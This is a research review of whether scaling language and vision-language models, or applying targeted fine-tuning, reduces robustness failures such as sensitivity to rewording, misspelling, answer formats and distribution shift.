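# Do larger models fix robustness failures? Model scale compared with targeted fixes for brittle behaviour

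## Robustness failures, model scale and targeted fixes

A language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when somebody rewords it, misspells a word or adds an irrelevant sentence. Vision-language models, which take images and text together, fail in similar ways. Researchers call these robustness failures. Developers can respond by training a larger model, in the hope that the failure disappears along with other mistakes, or by training the same model on examples like the ones it got wrong.

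Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tested both larger models and targeted fixes on reworded questions. Two commercial models each paraphrased multiple-choice questions from four standard tests, giving three wordings of every question. The study kept only the questions that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly under all eight orderings of the choices in only one or two of the three wordings. Choi's consistency score, converted back from its logarithmic scale, gives the average standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings. On general-knowledge questions, this deviation was about 22 percentage points for the 8B model, 11 for the 70B model of the same series and 10 for the 405B model.

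Choi then trained the 8B model on paraphrased questions, with instructions to restate each question and check that the answer stayed the same. The spread fell to 16 points, an improvement about half as large as the 70B model's. Accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with 87% for the 70B model. On mathematics questions, the extra training again made the small model steadier, but its accuracy dropped from 74% to 69%. The test overstates how much both scale and training improve steadiness, because Choi picked questions on which the original 8B model was inconsistent. Almost any other model, including the retrained one, would look steadier on them.

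### Parameters, training and model families

The "8B" in the name stands for 8 billion parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Most of that adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards, such as teaching the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A targeted fix is training data, a training objective or a procedure chosen to remove one known failure, and it is usually applied through fine-tuning.

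Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or both, and the two do not always increase together. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and beat the larger original GPT-4 on overall benchmark performance. Researchers therefore prefer to compare sizes within a model family, a set of models released under one name with broadly similar design and training, such as the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1.

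Mixture-of-experts models make model sizes harder to compare. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, so its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, are far fewer than its total. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, but fewer active parameters than Llama 3.1 70B.

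Whether total or active parameter count is the better guide to a mixture-of-experts model's performance may depend on the task. Total count seems better for recall of obscure facts. In an analysis by Bojie Li, which Benjamin and Lawrence re-examined in a 2026 forum post, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in these models' scores, and active parameters explained 51%. The same need not hold for robustness.

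### Lack of robustness and lack of ability

A robustness failure occurs when a model that can otherwise do a task gives a wrong or changed answer because of a change to the input or setting that should not matter. The model must be able to do the task, because one that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent. On Choi's mathematics questions, Mistral 7B was right only 34% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 74%, yet Mistral's accuracy varied less across wordings (a spread of 15 points against 26). *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found this pattern across many models and datasets. Consistency was high at both ends of the accuracy range, so the plot was U-shaped. Accuracy and consistency rose together only among models of 16 billion parameters or more, with a correlation of 0.79.

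Robustness scores can also be meaningless for weak models. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split text into tokens in unusual ways and measured how much accuracy fell. On multiple-choice tests, the 4B model often failed to follow the instructions, and its robustness scores came out negative or arbitrary. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no robustness in any that scored under 70% on unaltered inputs, whatever their size.

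A common remedy is to test a model only on items it got right before they were altered. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* because a mistake on an altered input could otherwise reflect a lack of either robustness or capability. Robustness can improve without a gain in capability. In the tokenization study, accuracy on multilingual mathematics stayed at 44–45% from the 4B to the 14B model, while the share of that accuracy lost to odd tokenization fell from 21% to 16%.

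Many studies report only accuracy on the original inputs and accuracy on the altered inputs. The robustness gap is the first minus the second. For example, a small model that falls from 50% to 40% has a gap of 10 percentage points, and a large model that falls from 95% to 88% has a gap of 7.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original inputs | 50% | 95% |
| Accuracy on altered inputs | 40% | 88% |
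| Robustness gap | 10 points | 7 points |
| Drop relative to original accuracy | 20% | 7.4% |
| Wrong on altered inputs | 60% | 12% |
| Growth in wrong answers after the change | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |

The large model is modestly better by the absolute gap, and its relative drop is little more than a third of the small model's. It also makes four fifths fewer errors on altered inputs (12% compared with 60%), but 45 of those 48 points were already there on the original inputs. Most of the difference therefore comes from the large model being better at the task, and only 3 points come from its smaller gap. The large model does worse on the measure in the last row, because altering the inputs more than doubles its errors and raises the small model's by a fifth.

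All of these measures are defensible, and published studies differ in which they use. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name "accuracy drop" for both the absolute and the percentage drop. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on corrupted images, reports drops in points but counts a failure as severe when the drop exceeds a tenth of the original accuracy. By that rule, the small model above fails severely (a 10-point drop against a limit of 5) and the large one does not (7 against 9.5).

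Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) counts every item whose correctness changes in either direction, because a model that gets a question right only after rewording still depends on the wording. If ten answers in a hundred become wrong and ten others become right, the robustness gap is zero and the FLUKE score is 20%. The choice of measure can also determine whether larger models look better. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025), changing the input sometimes affected larger models' exact-match scores more than smaller models', but the larger models' output generally fluctuated less on a separate measure.

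### How to read a scaling study

A scaling study runs one test on models of several sizes and plots the result against size. Size is normally plotted on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the slope of a fitted line gives the change in the result per tenfold increase in parameters. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partly worked solutions to school mathematics problems, some with a planted fault. They measured robustness as accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it. The slope was 0.194 for wrong arithmetic, so a model with ten times the parameters kept, on average, about 19 percentage points more of its original accuracy. The slope was 0.065 for changed units of measurement and 0.006 for superfluous remarks.

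Robustness can improve, stay flat or worsen as models get larger, and one model family can show all three patterns on the same tasks. In *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at 7B, 14B and 72B with several kinds of noise in the prompt. With word substitutions, the robustness gap shrank with size, from 6.8 points to 3.7 and then 1.6. With one kind of sentence-level noise, it fell from 5.1 points to 3.1, then stayed roughly flat at 3.4. With character-level misspellings, it grew from 3.1 points to 5.4 and then 12.3. After fine-tuning on pairs of clean and noisy prompts, the 72B model had a gap of 0.9 points on misspellings.

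However, chance can distort a trend based on only three model sizes. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of new parameters and the order of the examples, which researchers fix with a number called a seed. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early account of their work, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) found that the seed, or the choice between two nearby saved versions of the same model, could matter more than a doubling of size and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. In the full study, they therefore fine-tuned each classification model with at least three seeds and plotted the median, lowest and highest results. A study with one run per size cannot distinguish a small effect of size from this random variation.

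### What else changes with size

Even a clear trend in robustness across model sizes does not show that parameter count caused it, because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways. Howe and colleagues used the Pythia family partly for this reason. Its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5, which is much more capable. However, its developers put the models through several stages of post-training and did not release the 18 trillion tokens of training data.

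In Choi's results, Qwen3 4B was more accurate and more consistent on mathematics than Qwen3 30B. Choi suggests this could be due to distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger model's output. If so, part of the 4B model's strength comes from a larger model, even though it would look like evidence against scale on a chart of robustness against model size.

Models that share a final stage of training can still differ in more than size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' answers, at 1B, 3B and 8B parameters. All three shared a final stage of training on 26 million human or machine preferences between answers. An attack that inserts sentences into the text succeeded more often on the larger models, although the 3B model was generally the hardest to fool. But the two smaller models started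 from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1.

Comparisons across companies are even less controlled. *None of the Others* (2025) altered multiple-choice questions so that memorised answers would not help, and found that the drop in accuracy did not correlate well with model size. Newer models tended to lose less accuracy, which may reflect better training methods as much as size.

Many leading models have no published parameter count, so outsiders have to infer their size from serving speed, price or performance. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose size the company did not disclose. Aravindan and Kejriwal assigned 500 billion, 1.2 trillion and 2 trillion parameters to the small, medium and large closed models in their regression, and argue that a logarithmic axis makes the exact figure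 unimportant. That holds for small errors, but the errors may be large. When Benjamin and Lawrence corrected scoring and dataset problems in Li's analysis, its estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They take the drop as evidence that the method is fragile, not that the lower figure is correct. On Aravindan and Kejriwal's logarithmic axis, a change that large covers more than a quarter of the distance between the smallest and largest models.

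Information about training data is scarcer still. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data and training compute were among the least transparent topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. This overlap can distort measurements of robustness, because a model that has memorised the original questions will do well on them and worse on altered ones. The gap between the two scores may be due more to leaked test questions than to sensitivity to wording.

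Finally, a test can saturate, with scores so close to the top or bottom of the range that differences between models can't show. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's study, the effect of superfluous remarks barely changed with model size because the models kept 99% of their accuracy on average, which left almost no failure for scale to fix. A flat trend at 50% would instead have shown that larger models were no more robust. Howe and colleagues varied the strength of their attacks from task to task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%.

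### Four causes of failure

Whether a larger model helps probably depends on why the failure happens. Some failures come from weak ability. For example, a model that cannot reliably check a sum will carry a planted arithmetic error through to its answer. Anything that improves its arithmetic should help, including more parameters.

Other failures come from the training data. People seldom write down what is obvious to them, a tendency known as reporting bias, so their captions rarely include how many objects are in a picture or where each one is. A larger model trained on more captions of this kind still has few examples to learn counting or spatial relations from. A modest amount of data that includes these details may help more than a much larger amount of ordinary captions.

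The training objective can itself cause robustness failures. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their misconceptions. Post-training that rewards human approval can favour agreeing with the user over being accurate. A larger model may fit such an objective more closely and so do worse at what its users want, which is called inverse scaling.

The fourth cause is an attacker who searches for an input that makes a particular model fail. Ordinary rewording and misspelling are not aimed at a particular model, but an attacker can try thousands of variations, keep the one that works and start again when the developer replaces the model. Whether an attack succeeds then depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the model. Adversarial training, which repeatedly trains a model on inputs altered to defeat it, has to keep up as attacks change.

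## Why a larger model might be more robust

The best theoretical argument for larger models is that they can fit data more smoothly. In a smooth model, a small change to the input can cause only a small change in the output, so it should rarely change the answer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all.

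### The universal law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant measures how smooth a model is. It is the largest change in output per unit of distance between any two possible inputs. Moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1 if the constant is 1, but can change it by up to 1 if the constant is 10.

A model with about n parameters can usually fit n training examples, just as n equations can usually determine n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke showed that fitting them smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is how many numbers describe each input. More generally, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(nd/p).

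Suppose there are 10,000 examples, each described by 100 numbers, so nd is one million. Leaving out constant factors, a model with 10,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least √(1,000,000/10,000), or 10. The minimum falls to 5 with 40,000 parameters and to 1 with a million. If the two possible answers are outputs of −1 and +1, inputs must be at least 2 apart to get opposite answers from a model with a constant of 1, but only 0.2 apart if the constant is 10.

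The proof relies on counting the functions a model can represent. When the dimension d is large, a smooth function gives almost the same output for most random inputs, so any one such function is very unlikely to match n random labels. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p), as in the law.

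The theorem has several conditions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere do, for example, and so do many less regular distributions.
- The labels contain some noise. Without it, a small model might fit the data both perfectly and smoothly.
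- The model's training error is below the noise level, so the model has memorised part of the noise.
- The output varies smoothly with the parameters, and no parameter is extremely large.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions. Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removed the limit on parameter size for a common class of two-layer networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derived a version for classifiers, which again need on the order of nd parameters to be both accurate on their training data and stable. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped the isoperimetry condition. According to a summary in *Does Order Matter* (2026), this line of work gives a minimum of order n^(1/d) for data in any bounded region. This minimum does not depend on p, so with enough data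 in few dimensions, even a very large model cannot fit the noise smoothly.

The worked example leaves out constants that greatly change its result. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the theorem with the square root multiplied by ε/512, where ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level. This factor reduces the example's guaranteed minimum from 10 to roughly 0.02 or less. The law is therefore a better guide to how the minimum changes with model size than to how smooth any particular model is.

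### What the law leaves open

The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for smoothness. In the example, a model with 100 million parameters could have a Lipschitz constant as low as 0.1, but it could also have one of 50. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find the smooth solution. The usual upper bound on a transformer's Lipschitz constant grows with the number of layers, as *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) explains, because it multiplies the constants of successive blocks. Real models may be far smoother than this bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect depth alone to make them smoother.

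A model can also fit its training data smoothly without learning the task. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit by building a function that stores every training example and surrounds each one with a smooth bump. Almost every new input would fall outside the bumps, where the function returns zero.

The formula depends on the number of parameters per training example, so √(nd/p) stays the same if a developer doubles both the parameters and the data. The law still applies to a small model trained to copy a large one, unless the large model is exponentially large. It no longer applies if training stops before the model fits the noise.

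Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this reasoning highly speculative, and the estimate depends heavily on d, the effective number of dimensions. Because neighbouring pixels are strongly related, d is much smaller than the number of pixels. They assumed it was about a hundred times smaller, or a couple of thousand, but they also cite an estimate of about 40. With d at 40 and their 14 million images, a robust model would need only about 0.6 billion parameters, which some networks trained for robustness already had.

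The law is harder still to apply to language models. Many words can follow most sentences, so fitting the training text below the noise level would mean memorising which word came next. Even the largest Pythia model has only one parameter for every 25 training tokens, probably far too few to memorise most of the text. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is closer to the theorem's setting, because a large model can memorise all of them.

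Text also changes in discrete steps, so edits can't be made arbitrarily small. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with the largest shift in a model's output distribution after the smallest allowed edit, such as one changed character. Limiting that shift for every input guarantees robustness to small edits. This is a reasonable goal for misspellings but a poor one for rewording. A paraphrase may change most of the characters without changing the meaning, and adding "not" should often change the answer even though it changes few characters.

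### Effective robustness and the accuracy line

The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case anywhere in the input space. Most users care more about average accuracy under distribution shift, when the data differ somewhat from the training data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers on such shifts. One test set, ImageNetV2, had been made by other researchers, who repeated the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. People do about equally well on both, but most classifiers of the time were around 12 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

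Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on the new images against accuracy on the original ones. The 78 models with standard training fell almost exactly on one line, which explained nearly all the variation in their ImageNetV2 accuracy. A better model on the old images was thus predictably better on the new ones. Effective robustness is the height of a model above this line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

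Suppose a small model scores 70% on ordinary images and 58% on shifted ones, and a larger model scores 78% and 68%. If the line predicts those shifted scores, both models have an effective robustness of zero. The larger model gets ten more shifted images right in every hundred, but its higher ordinary accuracy accounts for the whole gain. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, two real networks of the same design with 18 and 152 layers, show this pattern. ResNet-18 had 69.8% ordinary accuracy and an effective robustness of 0.46 points on ImageNetV2, while ResNet-152 had 78.3% and 0.27 points.

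The robustness gap can narrow without any gain in effective robustness. The line is straight only on a logit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. If its slope on that scale is 1, a line that pairs 70% accuracy on the original test with 58% on the shifted test also pairs 95% with about 92%. The gap falls from 12 points to 3 while effective robustness stays at zero. If a scaling study reports only a shrinking gap, the larger models may therefore only be better at the task.

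Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a similar linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data for satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. The relationship held across model designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for images of tissue samples. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy training data together with irrelevant features can break or even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

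The targeted fixes of the time did little better than scale. Taori and colleagues tested 86 models with some fix for robustness, such as adversarial training or specially altered training images. Most gained no effective robustness on natural shifts, and some gained it but lost accuracy. On video frames that look nearly identical to people, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but such training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points. In 2020, a generally better model was the safer choice for raising accuracy on unfamiliar photographs.

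Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that raised several models above the line, and it raised them only slightly. The largest gain among the more accurate models was 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories of images instead of 1,000. Another network trained on 300 times the usual amount of data ended up slightly below the line. When Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of the images, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change, so more of the same data moved models along the line, as a larger network did.

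### What made CLIP more robust

OpenAI's CLIP was the first model to rise well above the line. It learned to match pictures with their captions from 400 million examples, and it classifies a new picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop. Its developers had already found that neither the size nor the design of the network affected this robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five other possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

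| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets | None |
| Source of the training images | Training on varied Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Large |
| Captions during training | Captions compared with category labels on the same images | None |
| Wording of the prompts at test time | More than a hundred combinations of phrases and category names | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
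| Contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone | Little or none |

To test whether captions made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model to match these images with their captions and another to predict their category labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, well below CLIP's. Starting the caption model with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

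They then ran the reverse test on about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, on which CLIP training was known to give good robustness. They took a network trained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose text contained exactly one ImageNet category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. Its effective robustness was also similar. Captions mattered mainly because they let developers collect varied pictures without labelling them by hand.

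This design separates the effect of captions from that of pictures well, but it is less informative about the amount of data. On that question, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments with subsets of much smaller datasets, and Taori and colleagues had warned that quantity might start to matter only above ImageNet's size. The experiments also did not identify what about the Flickr pictures helped. An obvious possibility is that CLIP had trained on pictures like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training pictures that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own pictures did. Performance barely fell, so close resemblance alone cannot explain the result.

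*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives some reason to reconsider whether language contributes to robustness. Vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on unfamiliar images, and the best scored 0.87, against 0.79 for the best model trained on a large set of images without text. The study attributes part of this lead to language. But it compares raw accuracy across models that differ in many ways, so Fang and colleagues' test on identical pictures is better evidence.

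### Newer tests on language and vision-language models

These image classifiers are all small and old by current standards. The closest counterpart for language models is *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 6,000 saved versions of models to compare loss, a measure of prediction error, on general text with loss on the correct answers to common tests. As a model improved, the two losses fell together along a smooth curve. Changing the training text moved models to a different curve, but model size had little or no effect on which curve they followed. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, changed little.

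Two models with the same training text and the same training loss should therefore perform about equally well on the tests, regardless of size. The larger one usually does better because it reaches a lower loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test reworded or corrupted questions, so their result extends the image findings to new tasks but not directly to robustness failures. The models they trained themselves also had only about 420 million parameters.

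*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested robustness more directly, looking at misleading associations in the training data of 194 CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test the models judged hair colour, which is correlated with gender. In another they told city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, could suggest the wrong answer. The researchers scored each model on the group of images where it did worst.

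| | ImageNet accuracy | Hair colour, worst group | Car type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with parameter count | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change in a larger model of the same family with the same data | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The last row is the best controlled, but its average for cars combines 12 comparisons in which the larger model did better and 13 in which it did worse. Size therefore did not dependably reduce or worsen this failure. Training data appeared to matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. The two sets of models did not contain the same designs, which may explain some of the difference.

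*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that common quality filters reduced the cultural diversity of the data. It also found that performance on common Western-centred tests stopped improving much at 100 billion examples, while performance on tests of cultural diversity and less common languages still improved. More raw data can therefore help if the missing material is rare but present, although this is an expensive way to collect it.

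*MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested generative language models by changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In the Gemma 3 family, the relative drop in accuracy grew with model size. Across open models, the median drop was 4.2 points in Chinese and 12.1 in Twi, a Ghanaian language with far less training text. The difference between languages is consistent with an effect of training data, although the study did not vary that data.

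### Predictions for each cause of failure

If a failure comes from weak ability, a larger model should make fewer mistakes on altered inputs, roughly in proportion to its improvement on ordinary ones. The gains should shrink once the model has mastered the task. Otmakhova and colleagues found this pattern on school mathematics, where Llama 3.1 improved greatly from 8B to 70B and little or not at all from 70B to 405B. To outperform scaling in such cases, a targeted fix would have to make a model more robust than its accuracy on ordinary inputs predicts, or achieve the same robustness with fewer resources.

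The CLIP and car-type results suggest that when the training data don't cover a skill, such as counting, the choice of data should matter more than the number of parameters.

Neither the law nor the accuracy line gives a way to fix a faulty training objective. The law concerns how smoothly a model fits its training targets, not whether those targets are right.

The theorem applies most closely to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the steep places that the Lipschitz constant measures. If size allows a model to be smooth but doesn't make it smooth, ordinary training of larger models should bring uneven gains against attacks. Adversarial training pushes a model towards smoothness, so it should work better in large models than in small ones, as experiments with image classifiers had already suggested.

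## Changes of wording, spelling and format

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and, in most tests, outputs the most likely one. If "A" has a probability of 48% and "B" has 45%, a small change to the prompt can reverse their order, but the same change would not alter the answer if "A" had 95%. A model that usually answers a question correctly can therefore get it wrong because of a typing error or a different layout. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier work consistent with this explanation, in which models' answers depended less on the prompt when the models were more confident. That work also found larger models comparatively robust.

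Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived an approximate limit on such disturbances. For two prompts with the same meaning, the log probability of the next token can differ by at most the distance between the model's internal representations of the prompts, multiplied by how steeply the output changes there. This steepness acts as the Lipschitz constant, but around one prompt instead of over all possible inputs. Liu and Chu also found that the template, the fixed text around a question, usually affects the output scores more than the question does.

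A misspelling changes scores because it breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens. Rewording can also change them because models group prompts by shared words more than by shared meaning, according to evidence cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). Models also favour answers in certain positions, so reordering the options can change which one they choose. Brackets can matter because some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, turn "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter that the model has to write never appears in the question as a separate token.

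### How to measure prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is how much results vary across prompts that mean the same thing. Researchers commonly report the difference in accuracy between the best and worst prompts, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, or the share of answers that change. As with the robustness gap, the two accuracy measures can miss changes that cancel out across questions, while the share of changed answers includes them.

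Sadrieh estimated how much sensitivity to wording the best-to-worst spread misses. For each question, Sadrieh took the gap between the model's best and worst scores across wordings, then averaged these gaps. This average would equal the spread between the best and worst wordings overall if one wording were best on every question and another were always worst. Across 11 tests and four models, the overall spread was on average 54% smaller than the average per-question gap. So more than half of the sensitivity came from particular pairings of question and wording, and choosing a generally good prompt would not remove it.

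The largest figures still come from comparing the best and worst results. Sclar and colleagues, cited by Sadrieh, found a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B. They also found that average performance improved from the 7B to the 70B version, but the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156.

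### Evidence that larger models are steadier

Otmakhova and colleagues altered school mathematics problems in 13 ways and tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on them. The table shows the share of problems on which the alteration changed whether the model's answer was correct.

| Change to the problem | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Active to passive voice | 11% | 2% | 6% |
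| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Names and objects from other regions | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of all 13 changes | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Each test had about 100 problems, so one percentage point is about one problem. Over all 13 tests, correctness changed on 140 problems for the 8B model, 54 for the 70B model and 71 for the 405B model. The improvement from 8B to 70B is too large to be chance, but the slight worsening from 70B to 405B, 17 problems in about 1,300, could easily be chance.

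Larger models handled negation hardly any better than smaller ones, but negation is an unusual test of robustness. Adding "not" to a mathematics problem often changes the right answer, and the models went wrong by answering as if it hadn't. Ignoring a change that matters is close to the opposite of a robustness failure. Otmakhova and colleagues take these errors as a sign that the models had memorised the problems.

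In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the answer scores of 50 open models into interactions. An interaction is the effect that a group of words has together, beyond the effects of its parts. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, it is the model's score for the right answer with both words present, minus the score with only "green", minus the score with only "hand", plus the score with neither. If these scores were 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the interaction would be 1.6. The interactions of all possible groups of words add up exactly to the model's score, so the researchers could trace a changed answer to particular groups.

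In one of their examples, the question was which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model switch from the right option to a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues' sensitivity score, which can range from 0 to 2, is the average relative change in the important interactions when the template changes. Qwen2.5 72B had the lowest score, 1.27, and Mistral 7B the highest, 1.75. Within each model series, the score fell as parameter count rose. It also fell with instruction tuning and with worked examples in the prompt, and a single example produced most of that second reduction. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than ordinary ones, even with similar numbers of active parameters. Qin and colleagues suggest that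 changing the format may send the same question through different blocks of the model.

Low-order interactions, which involve no more than a third of the words, were already the most stable, and their stability improved most with model size. High-order interactions, which involve more than two thirds of the words, stayed highly unstable. These results don't explain why larger models learn simple combinations more reliably than complex ones. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so the score also records many changes that don't affect the answer. A lower score goes with more consistent answers, but the score does not count errors.

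### Evidence that size makes little difference

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about images. They wrote the options in 48 formats, varying the labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after them and the separator between options. They also rotated the options to remove the effect of their order. On one high-resolution test, the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 2.7 for the 32B version. (The paper's text gives 7.1 points for the 7B model, but the model's lowest and highest accuracies are 72.65% and 81.71%.) The 7B model beat the 32B one in 7 of the 48 formats.

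Gemma 3's spread instead increased with size, from 3.9 points at 4B to 5.9 at 27B. The larger model was also more accurate, at 45% compared with 34%, but its spread was still slightly larger as a share of its accuracy. GPT-5.2 nano and the more accurate GPT-5.2 mini had the same spread, 4.2 points.

Tokenization explains some of the differences between model families. Gemma 3's tokenizer kept the option label as a separate token in every format, and Gemma 3 had the lowest variation among the seven models in the main comparison. Models whose tokenizers merged the label with its punctuation in some formats often lost accuracy in those formats. A larger model with the same tokenizer still receives the merged tokens, although its extra parameters can help it process them correctly.

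Rewording a goal can also make models judge robots inconsistently. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models by having them score recordings of robots from 1 to 5 for progress towards a stated goal. The test has 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrased goals. It counts a reversal when the same recording gets a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another.

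The largest rewordings replaced a description of the action with a description of the result, or vice versa. On these, Gemma 3 12B reversed on 21% of recordings and the 27B model on 32%. Jeung and colleagues conclude that reversals tend to increase with size, but their other results are mixed. Qwen3-VL reversed on 20% of recordings at 4B, 26% at 8B, 19% at 32B and 26% at 235B. In the Llama 4 family, the smaller Scout reversed on 56% and the larger Maverick on 36%.

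Most of these models also judged poorly, with scores that differed from the human ones by about a point on average on the five-point scale, so weak ability may account for many of the reversals. A 4B model trained on labelled robot recordings had a reversal rate of only 9% and an average error of less than half a point. Jeung and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B with an added penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. Its reversal rate fell from 20% to 6%, and its average error from 1.02 to 0.37. But the training data included the correct scores, so some of the improvement came from learning the task.

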